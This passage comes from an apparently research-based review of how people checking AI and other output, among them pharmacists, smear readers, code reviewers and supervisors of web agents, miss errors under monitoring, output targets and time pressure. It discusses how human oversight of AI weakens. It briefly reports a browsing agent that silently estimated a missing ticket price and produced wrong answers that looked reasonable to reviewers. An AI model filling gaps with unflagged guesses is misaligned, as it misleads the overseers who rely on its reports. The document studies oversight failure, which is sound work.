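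Both monitored groups also brought the coins back late more often. The share of students who missed the return time they had chosen rose by 35%, and the rise was similar under either penalty. Taking more care over the coins can't explain this, because the group with the €1 penalty was late too and its work was no better. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted, in the way that hurt them least.

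Evidence from call centres also links monitoring to better quality. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found that employees' calls scored higher for quality when less time passed between assessments. The analysis covered more than 4,200 calls by 248 employees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?*. In a second study, 24 supervisors reported how often they used electronic monitoring and rated 204 employees. Supervisors who monitored more gave better ratings, but this result is weaker because the same supervisors supplied both figures.

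People looking for rare errors need to stay attentive for long periods, and being evaluated may help them do so. Claypoole and colleagues concluded from a 2019 experiment, which Siegel and colleagues reviewed, that an evaluator's presence can improve performance on tasks of sustained attention, although the tasks remain hard and stressful. Such tasks are closer to checking an AI's work than typing or answering calls are. The finding also fits the results at the hospital where pharmacists' accuracy improved when software alerted them to errors in orders they had just verified.

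### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Two meta-analyses of electronic monitoring express its effects as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version presented at a conference, covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. Siegel and colleagues covered 70 samples from 63 studies. The table gives the average correlations with their 95% confidence intervals:

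| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of all kinds | .05 (−.01 to .12), 37 samples | −.01 (−.06 to .03), 32 samples |
| Performance of the main task | .11 (.03 to .19), 26 samples | – |
| Stress | .19 (.15 to .23), 21 samples | .11 (.05 to .17), 34 samples |

Ravid's team published a larger analysis of 94 samples in 2022 and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, so it did not confirm the earlier small benefit for the main task. The 2022 analysis again found more stress among monitored people, but the effect was modest. With a correlation of .11, the average monitored person would be more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored people, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

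The average effect of monitoring on performance can be close to zero even if monitoring has large effects in particular workplaces. Suppose in five experiments the employer records speed, and participants finish 10% more items but catch 10% fewer errors. In five others the employer records accuracy, and participants finish 10% fewer items but catch 10% more errors. The average change across all ten experiments is zero for both output and accuracy.

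Siegel and colleagues analysed quantity and quality separately, and the average correlation with monitoring was −.01 for each. This is the best evidence against the idea that monitoring generally makes people faster and more careless. But they did not separate studies in which the employer recorded quality from those in which it recorded only speed, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Effects do seem to differ between studies. They estimate that the true correlation with performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies, which would put most of the correlations between about −.2 and .2.

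Averages can also hide differences between people. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context* (Aiello and Kolb, 1995) describes a data-entry experiment in which highly skilled participants keyed more when monitored, while less skilled ones keyed less. An employer that tested monitoring on its most skilled staff could get a misleadingly good result.

The pooled studies also provide little evidence about quotas. Siegel and colleagues could examine both performance and the use of performance targets in some samples, but only four of these had a target. Monitoring had no measurable effect on performance in those four, but they are too few to show that quotas are harmless.

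### Stress from being watched or from the job

Siegel and colleagues found no average relationship between monitoring and stress in laboratory experiments (a correlation of .00), but a correlation of .16 in field studies. One explanation is that a few minutes of monitoring in a laboratory matter little to a student who will never see the employer again. Another is that monitored jobs are often more stressful for other reasons. Monitoring is easiest to introduce where work is simple and repetitive, as in call centres, and such jobs may also bring heavy workloads and little freedom. Most of the field studies only compared people with more and less monitoring, so they can't fully separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of the rest of the job.

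Henderson, Mahar and colleagues (1998), in *Electronic monitoring systems*, told participants that their data-entry speed was being recorded and penalised poor performance. The results indicated that monitoring with penalties can raise heart rate and blood pressure, even in a laboratory. The participants did not perform better, although the researchers had expected them to. Because the experiment combined monitoring with penalties, as many employers do, it doesn't show the effect of monitoring alone.

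### Feedback, purpose and control

Employers often say that they monitor staff to help them improve. In *Office Productivity in Computerized Settings*, a study of 20 computerised offices of the US Internal Revenue Service, Chalykoff and Nohria (1998) found that feedback on performance had a significant effect on productivity. They called management's focus on machine-generated statistics misguided. Monitoring records may therefore do little good until someone uses them to give employees useful feedback.

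Yet feedback from monitoring systems may also be stressful. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of .27 in the four samples where the system gave feedback and −.02 in the eleven where it did not. But all eleven samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces, so the gap could simply reflect the difference between laboratory and field studies again. The feedback may also have been of little use. A running count of completed items, for example, tells people how far behind they are without helping them do the work better.

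Explaining the purpose of monitoring seems to improve how people feel about it more reliably than how well they work. In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, people were more satisfied when employers were more open about monitoring (a correlation of .38, from four samples). Monitoring for safety or administrative purposes was associated with better performance of the main task (.20), while monitoring without a stated purpose was not (−.05). Siegel and colleagues found almost the reverse, with a correlation with performance of .03 when participants got no explanation and −.04 when the stated purpose was to maintain performance, though both figures could be due to chance. Neither meta-analysis gives employers much reason to expect that an explanation will make staff more accurate.

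Ravid and colleagues also found that people considered monitoring fairer when they had some control over how and when they were monitored. Only three samples related this control to performance, and the results were compatible with almost any effect. Neither meta-analysis tested control over the pace of work, which is a different kind of control. For example, a pharmacist could choose when to be monitored and still have to verify a prescription every 90 seconds.

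More intrusive monitoring, such as recording more kinds of behaviour or recording individuals instead of groups, was associated with worse performance (−.22, from six samples). This estimate is also uncertain, but it does not support the idea that employers get better work by recording more.

### AI compared with human evaluators

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people work differently when they expect an AI to judge the result. In November 2024 they hired 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. In both groups, the criteria were that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Workers earned a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image.

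| | Human evaluator | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a caption, in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption, in seconds | 94 | 85 |

Workers with an AI evaluator wrote about a fifth faster. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, those written for the AI got lower grades, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI did the grading. The captions weren't necessarily worse overall, because longer captions may earn higher grades. But the workers did shift towards quantity, even though accuracy was one of the criteria and nobody had asked for speed.

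The workers who expected an AI evaluator were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. Tool use doesn't seem to explain their lower grades, since captions written with help tended to be better. But it could be a problem in human review even when the results look good. If a reviewer who expects an AI to rate their work has another AI do the checking, the employer may still believe that a person compared the output with the evidence.

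An employer would still have strong reasons to choose the AI evaluator. Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. Using three graduate students cost $6,480, and they spent an average of 54 hours each.

People may also resist harsh treatment less when it comes from an AI manager. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people make a tool in the video game Minecraft, in three rounds of ten minutes. After each round, a manager rated them and set their pay. The manager was a person, a person advised by an AI, or one of two AI systems. One system rated workers by how quickly they advanced through the steps of making the tool, and the other had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos.

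Human managers working without AI paid an average of 29 cents a round, the AI that rated progress paid 18, and the other AI paid 11. Workers under the AI that rated progress found their treatment as fair as workers with human managers did, and their motivation did not fall measurably. Under the other AI, workers found their treatment less fair and their motivation fell. The study's title slightly overstates the result, because the estimates for motivation under the two AI systems overlap widely. The AI that rated progress may also have reduced motivation, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

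If professionals react in the same way, they may not protest when an AI sets an unreasonable standard. This is another reason not to rely on complaints, in addition to the results of Reilley's simulated pharmacy task.

Other studies disagree about how people respond to algorithms. Schlund and Zitek (2024) reported four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In two, participants who generated ideas under algorithmic surveillance performed worse than those under human surveillance. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call centre and felt less need to resist the algorithm when told its purpose was to help them develop. By contrast, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) suggest that people may accept tracking more readily when they believe no human is watching. People may be glad that no human is judging them and still resent an algorithm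 that misjudges them, for example by recording a four-minute check as slow without recording the phone call that made it necessary.

The experiments with real tasks also differed in what they rewarded. The workers in Almog's experiment competed for bonuses and could see how long their captions were, which may be why they wrote more. None of these experiments had participants check for errors, so the results can't show whether an AI monitor raises or lowers the rate of missed errors.

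### From students to licensed professionals

Siegel and colleagues warn that many studies of monitoring used undergraduates or clerical workers, and that most took place in laboratories or call centres. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Of the 32 samples with a measure of performance, 24 came from laboratories.

Licensed professionals have reasons to respond differently from students. A pharmacist who approves the wrong drug can harm a patient and lose their licence, so they may slow down where a student would not. Training may also help, as Family's comparison of pharmacists with students suggested. But a professional who depends on the job may find a target harder to ignore than a student who would lose only a little money. The size of an effect in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size in a pharmacy.

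The tendency to favour whatever is counted is more likely to carry over. It appeared among the Chinese factory workers and among the smear readers in Indianapolis, who kept to a quota they had set themselves. Professionals can also respond to monitoring in useful ways. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment by Gosnell and colleagues in which monitored airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a specific target. But the airline wanted to save fuel and measured how much was saved. The equivalent for people checking an AI's work would be a target for the share of errors they miss, which employers seldom know.

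Professional tennis is a rare case where AI reviews experts' decisions and the correct answer is known. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research showing that introducing AI review changed the number and kinds of mistakes umpires made. Nobody had reviewed the umpires' calls in this way before, so it is unclear whether they were responding to the AI or simply to being reviewed.

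## Programmers reviewing AI-written code under output targets

One company told its programmers to double their output with AI. The target applied to the people who submitted code, not to those who checked it. Output roughly doubled, AI wrote most of the code, and the share of changes that programmers later undid did not rise. The case mainly tests what happens when AI output grows faster than the number of reviewers, so it may not be a counterexample to the findings from pharmacies and smear laboratories.

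### An order to double output

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits with a description. A colleague usually reads the edits, comments on them, and approves or rejects them. Merging a pull request adds the edits to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The paper describes no penalty for missing the target, so it was closer to an expectation than a quota.

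The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output changed little when the company announced the target and rose as individual developers took up AI tools. By a cautious estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Much of the reviewers' extra work therefore probably came from the tools, although the study can't isolate the target's contribution.

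### Twice the load for each reviewer

The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI reviewers took on much of the extra work, examining about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The company also began to approve some changes automatically. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

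These percentages look different once the growth in volume is included. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards:

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but nearly nine in ten of the additional pull requests got no human comment. Good code may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If reviewers had read everything as carefully as before and found problems equally often, their comments should have doubled too. One innocent explanation is that AI reviewers had already found the simpler faults.

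Review did not get faster. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision and drew about 9% more human comments. These times include waiting, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of changes through full review.

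Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be giving code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with signs of AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests without such signs, the figure was 46%. Programmers don't always label their AI use, so some of the second group may also have been AI-written.

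*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviews with 24. The interviewees described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. But 71% of those asked said their reviews had shifted towards larger matters such as design and intent, which may be a better use of their time than looking for typos.

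*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of short programming competitions, comes closer than either of those studies to isolating the effect of a deadline. Some participants preferred AI to write code in small pieces they could check, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny.

### What a reverted change measures

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study period than at the beginning. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

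But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. Counting reverts therefore misses some errors, much as counting voluntary error reports does in a hospital pharmacy.

Developers often repair faulty code instead of reverting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for changes that fixed defects in earlier ones. In popular public projects, 3.7% of merged pull requests from AI agents needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of those from people. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

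Counts of fixes and reverts can rank the same AI products differently. OpenAI's Codex had the highest rate of fixes among the five coding agents in that study, but the lowest rate of reverts in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), at 6.1% within 90 days, compared with 11.5% for people. Both studies used pull requests from the same public collection but selected different parts of it. Kraishan identified reverts by the messages attached to later changes in the same file. That method misses bad code that a developer rewrites without mentioning a revert, and it may count a revert of somebody else's change.

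At He's company, bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. It is unclear whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones that reviewers had missed.

Reverts are also a poor guide to security. A program with a security flaw can work normally for honest users, so nobody has a reason to undo the change until an attacker or an auditor finds the flaw. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 22.7% of the problems that code-scanning tools found in AI agents' changes were still in the latest version of the software. Not all of the problems were security flaws.

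A gradual decline in code quality is even harder to detect this way, because each change may be acceptable by itself while the program becomes harder to understand and alter. The evidence that AI causes this decline is mixed. An earlier study by He found that public projects became more complex after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, but a controlled experiment found that developers who later worked on code written with AI were at no disadvantage.

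Reverts can also come late. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) reports median delays of 60 and 250 days before reverts for two groups of Linux changes. He's data end in April 2026, when output was double its original level, which left many defects from the busiest months little time to appear.

Researchers can instead measure how long merged code lasts before someone modifies it, but the result can depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) made 22 comparisons between code from the AI agent Devin and human code. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code appeared to need modification sooner in 15 of the comparisons. That number fell to 3 when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

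### People checking agents with known errors

None of these measures shows how often reviewers miss errors. To measure this, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used the agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

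Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available, a miss rate of 61%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so an employer would have learned very little by asking reviewers whether they were sure.

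In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but only 35 tasks included a test that targeted the task's requirements and produced evidence that could expose the defect. In one task, for example, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have exposed it. In five of the 35 tasks, participants did not recognise what the evidence meant.

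Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This difference doesn't prove that more time would have prevented the misses, since people who find a defect also need time to fix it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, better AI could make reviewers less alert by leaving longer gaps between visible failures. Feedback might help. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they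 fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the rise.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help people find errors. Their agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code, leaving a trace of its steps and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

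In the second study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers therefore designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 employees then each judged eight finished answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

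| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the published averages. The miss rate was 46% with both displays, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. A manager who looked only at speed and overall accuracy would probably choose the new display, although participants caught no more errors with it and it seemed to leave them more confident when they were wrong. With only 12 participants, the difference in time could be due to chance.

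Neither experiment gave participants a production target, yet they missed about half of the errors. A reviewer's approval may therefore be weak protection against errors even when an employer adds no pressure.

### Tests, reverts and other readers

If reviewers miss so many defects, software teams must rely on other protection, such as automated tests. A test runs the program with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Once a programmer has written a test for a charge and an equal refund, the computer can repeat it after every change, however hurried the reviewer is. But tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, which is why the silent defects got through.

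AI reviewers can find some of the rest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on past changes to public software with known bugs. The best model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and, more encouragingly, 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and that were found later. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. The share of bugs that models found in public software rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. The AI reviewers at He's company were probably weaker than the best model in this test, because He's data end in April.

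Software teams can limit the harm from missed bugs because they keep earlier versions of their code and can often restore a working one within minutes of finding a problem. Suppose faster review raises the number of missed bugs from 5 a month to 10, but better monitoring cuts the average time to revert them from ten days to two. Users then face 20 days of faulty behaviour in total instead of 50. This doesn't work for errors that do their damage at once, such as a leak of customers' data, because restoring the old code doesn't make the data private again.

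Several people may also see the same code: its author, a reviewer, colleagues who later edit the file, and users who report faults. If three people read it independently and each misses 40% of defects, only about 6% of defects get past all three. AI weakens this protection when the author has not read the code closely and nobody else reviews it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large public collection got no review. Later repairs may not involve another person either. Among the fixes to agents' changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, about 70% came from the agent that made the original change.

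A pharmacy has only part of this protection. Its software can warn about dangerous drug combinations and compare pills with a reference image, but a pharmacist can't test a prescription on a copy of the patient first. Staff can correct a bottle until the patient collects it, and they can phone afterwards, but they can't undo a dose the patient has already taken. Fewer qualified people also check each prescription. A technician may have prepared it, but the pharmacist is often the last professional to see it, and the patient may not know which pills the doctor ordered.

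## Why checking weakened in some cases and held in others

None of the cases combines AI output, an enforced pace and a reliable count of missed errors. Each has only some of these features:

| Who checks | Did AI make the output? | Who sets the pace | Penalty for falling behind | How errors were measured | Result | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacists, Houston | No, doctors did | The queue of orders | None reported | Voluntary reports | More reported errors on busy shifts | Weak: past records, 92 errors |
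| Chain pharmacists | Software prepares prescriptions, sometimes with AI | Head office | Worse reviews, lower bonuses or discipline, allegedly | Surveys, lawsuits, one set of inspections | Staff reported skipping checks; effect on errors unknown | Weak |
| Smear readers, Indianapolis | A computer chose what to examine | Researchers | None | Second reading of every slide | False-negative fraction rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (P = .08) | Moderate: three readers, no control group |
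| Smear readers, Dallas | AI chose the cells to examine | No target reported | None reported | Share of cases called abnormal | Output up 27%, and more abnormal findings | Moderate for output, weak for misses |
| Pharmacists in an experiment | AI gave advice | The pharmacists | None | Known errors | Fewer misses overall with AI | Good overall, weak for wrong approvals by the AI |
| Pathologists in an experiment | AI gave estimates | A 10-second countdown | None | Known answers | More reliance on AI, but no more harmful switches | Moderate: few harmful switches |
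| Insurance coordinators | An algorithm predicted the length of stay | The target was agreement, not speed | Discipline, allegedly | Appeals only | Staff reportedly followed predictions they thought wrong | Weak: leaks and an unfinished lawsuit |
| Patent examiners | No, inventors did | The patent office | Possible loss of job | Decisions of two foreign offices | 10 to 19 more grants per 100 applications with half the time | Fairly strong: same people before and after promotion |
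| People under electronic monitoring | Usually not | Researchers or employers | Varied | Output and quality, seldom missed errors | Average effect near zero | Good for averages, weak for checkers |
| Programmers at one company | Yes, about 90% by the end | An executive, for writing code but not for reviewing it | None described | Changes later undone | Output doubled and reverts stayed flat | Good for output, weak for misses |

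The best evidence that an enforced pace does harm comes from patent examiners, who don't check AI output, and the best evidence that AI helps comes from pharmacists who had no time limit. Working out what happens when an employer combines AI with an enforced pace therefore requires some theory.

The cases where checking seemed to hold up also differ from one another. The smear readers in Dallas had a better tool. At the software company, the only evidence is that the rate of reverts stayed flat, which can happen even when many errors are missed.

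### Rewarding speed when nobody measures care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding one part of a job can make another part worse. In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the employer can't measure all of them. A factory that pays by the piece, for example, may get more pieces but of lower quality. For a checker, the measured task is clearing items and the unmeasured one is comparing each item with the evidence.

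In the simplest version, attention costs the worker the same wherever it goes. If clearing items earns a reward and care earns nothing, the worker puts all their attention into clearing items. The employer then does best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for speed, provided that work done without care is worthless. In a more general version, the employer should reward speed only if this difference is positive:

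value of a little more speed − value of the care it displaces

The argument assumes that speed and care compete for attention. If one makes the other easier, rewarding speed can improve both. For example, a pharmacist who learns what common pills look like may become faster and more accurate. The argument also assumes that the employer can't measure care well. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. This fits the coin-sorting experiment, in which students made fewer mistakes when a large part of their pay depended on accuracy.

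A target for writing code could weaken code review in the same way, because programmers generally do both. The target that He and colleagues studied counted merged changes, so an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own total. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people.

### Professional ethics and fear of liability

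Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers do a certain amount of work willingly, and that on a fixed wage they divide it between tasks as the employer asks. In the simplest model, even a tiny reward for speed is enough to stop them dividing it that way, because they don't mind which task gets their attention. A pharmacist who worries about patients does mind, so a small bonus might change little, though the threat of losing a job could change a lot.

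Ethics may not be enough to keep checking careful, though. The smear readers studied by Elsheikh and colleagues faced no penalty and felt guilty about thinking less about patients, yet they kept up the pace.

Fear of liability gives checkers a selfish reason to be careful, but only if someone is likely to trace a missed error back to them. Suppose a traced error costs a pharmacist $50,000, and patients or colleagues trace one miss in 100. Each miss then costs the pharmacist an average of $500. If 2% of prescriptions contain an error, and another 30 seconds of checking raises the chance of catching it by 15 percentage points, the extra check saves the pharmacist an average of $1.50. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.2%, it saves 15 cents. A pharmacist who values 30 seconds at 50 cents would do the extra check in the first case and skip it in the second. This invented example shows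 how someone can check less without being biased towards the software.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result, considering only their own gains and losses. In the worked example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker may stop checking when the institution would still want more. A small difference in checking skill can also lead one worker to delegate a task that another would do by hand.

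### How many errors remain after a shorter check

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula for the chance that an item still contains an error after a review of length r:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance of an error with no review, and p∞ is the chance that would remain however long the review lasted, because some errors are invisible to the reviewer, such as a correctly written prescription based on a wrong diagnosis. The reviewer's skill, κ (kappa), is how quickly review removes the errors it can find. The number e is about 2.718.

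Suppose that p0 is 5%, p∞ is 0.5% and κ is 0.05 per second. These numbers are invented, and the hourly figures assume that the reviewer does nothing but review:

| Review time per item | Items with an error after review | Miss rate | Items per hour | Errors let through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.55% | 11% | 40 | 0.22 |
| 60 seconds | 0.72% | 14% | 60 | 0.43 |
| 30 seconds | 1.50% | 30% | 120 | 1.80 |
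| 15 seconds | 2.63% | 53% | 240 | 6.30 |

Cutting review time from 60 seconds to 30 per item roughly doubles the share of items with an error. It also doubles the number of items that pass through each hour, so errors per hour rise about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.80.

The harm from speeding up depends on how much time people had to begin with. Cutting checking time from 90 seconds to 60 raises the miss rate by less than 4 percentage points, which a small study could easily fail to detect, while cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 raises the miss rate by more than 22 points. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about time pressure even if the same curve describes both groups of checkers.

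### Why a reviewer with a long queue checks fewer items

In practice, reviewers don't spend the same time on everything. They may look harder at an unusual request, or at a draft with a missing calculation. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the reviewer estimates each item's risk and then weighs the cost of review time against the expected loss from a missed error. In this version they set p∞ to zero, so enough review could catch every error. The reviewer examines an item only if its risk is above

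θ ÷ (κ × K)

where θ (theta) is the cost of a second of the reviewer's time and K is the loss from an error that gets through. K can include harm to customers and legal costs. When the queue grows, each second spent on one item delays more work, so θ rises and the reviewer lets more items through unread.

For example, suppose that missing an error is as bad as losing 2,000 seconds of a reviewer's time on a quiet day, and κ is again 0.05. The reviewer then examines anything with a risk above 1%. An item with a 5% risk gets 32 seconds, and one with a 1.5% risk gets 8. If a long queue makes each second twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 2%. The riskier item now gets 18 seconds and the other gets none. The reviewer also stops examining an item when its remaining risk falls to 2%, instead of 1%.

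This reviewer isn't lazy or tired. If K includes all the harm from a missed error, checking less may even be the best use of limited time, since other patients are waiting. But K may leave out much of the harm. A team loses time when an error it missed comes back for correction, whereas a pharmacy may never hear about a faulty prescription that goes home with a patient.

Busy periods can also bring riskier work. In one numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common without increasing the number of drafts. The extra checking and corrections lengthened the queue, and the threshold for examining a draft rose from about 11% to 33%.

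The model doesn't include a manager, but a penalty for lateness would have much the same effect as a longer queue, because both increase what people lose by spending another second on a check. Bartolucci and Vivo did not estimate their numbers from a real workplace, so the model can be used to explain how checking could decline, but not to predict by how much.

### Four routes to failure

Checkers can miss errors because they work too fast, but some in these cases apparently failed for other reasons. The cases suggest four causes, and several can affect the same person at once.

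The best-documented reason checking weakened is that people had less time per item. This fits the patent examiners, who made fewer obviousness rejections when they had fewer hours per application, and the radiologists who missed more when they read twice as fast. These people presumably wanted to find the flaws, so more time should help them.

A checker can also notice something odd and decide not to pursue it. The smear readers in Indianapolis did this with slightly unusual cells. Their thresholds for concern seemed to rise with their speed, though it is unclear how much harm this did. This threshold differs from the one in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, which determines whether a reviewer examines an item at all.

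Optional checks are easy to drop because often nobody records them. The Indianapolis readers stopped looking outside the fields their computer had selected, even when those fields lacked a type of cell they would normally have searched for. Most CVS pharmacists allegedly skipped checking the database of patients' opioid prescriptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits the loss of optional checks best, because these checks took time and earned no credit.

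A reviewer may also find an error and approve the output anyway because they could be penalized for disagreeing, as reportedly happened at naviHealth. This explanation has the weakest evidence of the four, since it rests on leaked documents and staff accounts, and UnitedHealth denies the lawsuit's allegations. No experiment described here tested a penalty for disagreeing.

Checks can fail without any of these pressures, as they did in the experiment with planted defects in an AI agent's code. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues attribute excessive reliance on AI partly to the incentives people commonly have when working with it, so better incentives might prevent some of the remaining misses.

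### When fewer AI errors make up for weaker checking

Even if people check less carefully, patients may be safer than before, because AI can reduce the number of errors that need catching. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, point out that the final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person fails to catch it:

share of items wrong after the check = AI's error rate × checker's miss rate

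Suppose people used to prepare prescriptions with 20 errors per 1,000, and a careful pharmacist missed 10% of the errors, so 2 per 1,000 reached patients. An AI system takes over and makes only 3 errors per 1,000, but the pharmacist, now in a hurry, misses 40% of them, so 1.2 per 1,000 reach patients. That is 40% fewer than before, even though the pharmacist's checking has become much worse.

The AI has to reduce errors by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. If the miss rate was 10% to begin with, the break-even points are:

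| New miss rate | Fall in errors needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 100% (nobody checks) | 90% |

An AI system that makes a tenth as many errors would therefore make up for removing even this careful check. If the original check was poor, a smaller reduction in errors would be enough. With a miss rate of 61%, as in the coding experiment, the AI would need to make only 39% fewer errors to make up for having no check.

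AI can also help the checker. At the miss rates Lester and colleagues found, their simple display would reduce pharmacists' overall misses if the AI flagged more than about 30% of the wrongly filled bottles. In the experiment, it flagged 22 of 24. Even if pharmacists missed half of the bottles that the AI wrongly approved, about twice the rate in the experiment, the AI would need to flag only about 75%.

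As AI improves, an hour of careful checking also prevents fewer errors. On the invented curve above, lengthening each review from 30 seconds to 60 catches about one more error for every extra hour of work. If the software made a tenth as many errors of every kind, catching one more would take nearly 11 extra hours. Those hours could still be worthwhile if the error might kill someone, but not if it is a misspelt word on a label.

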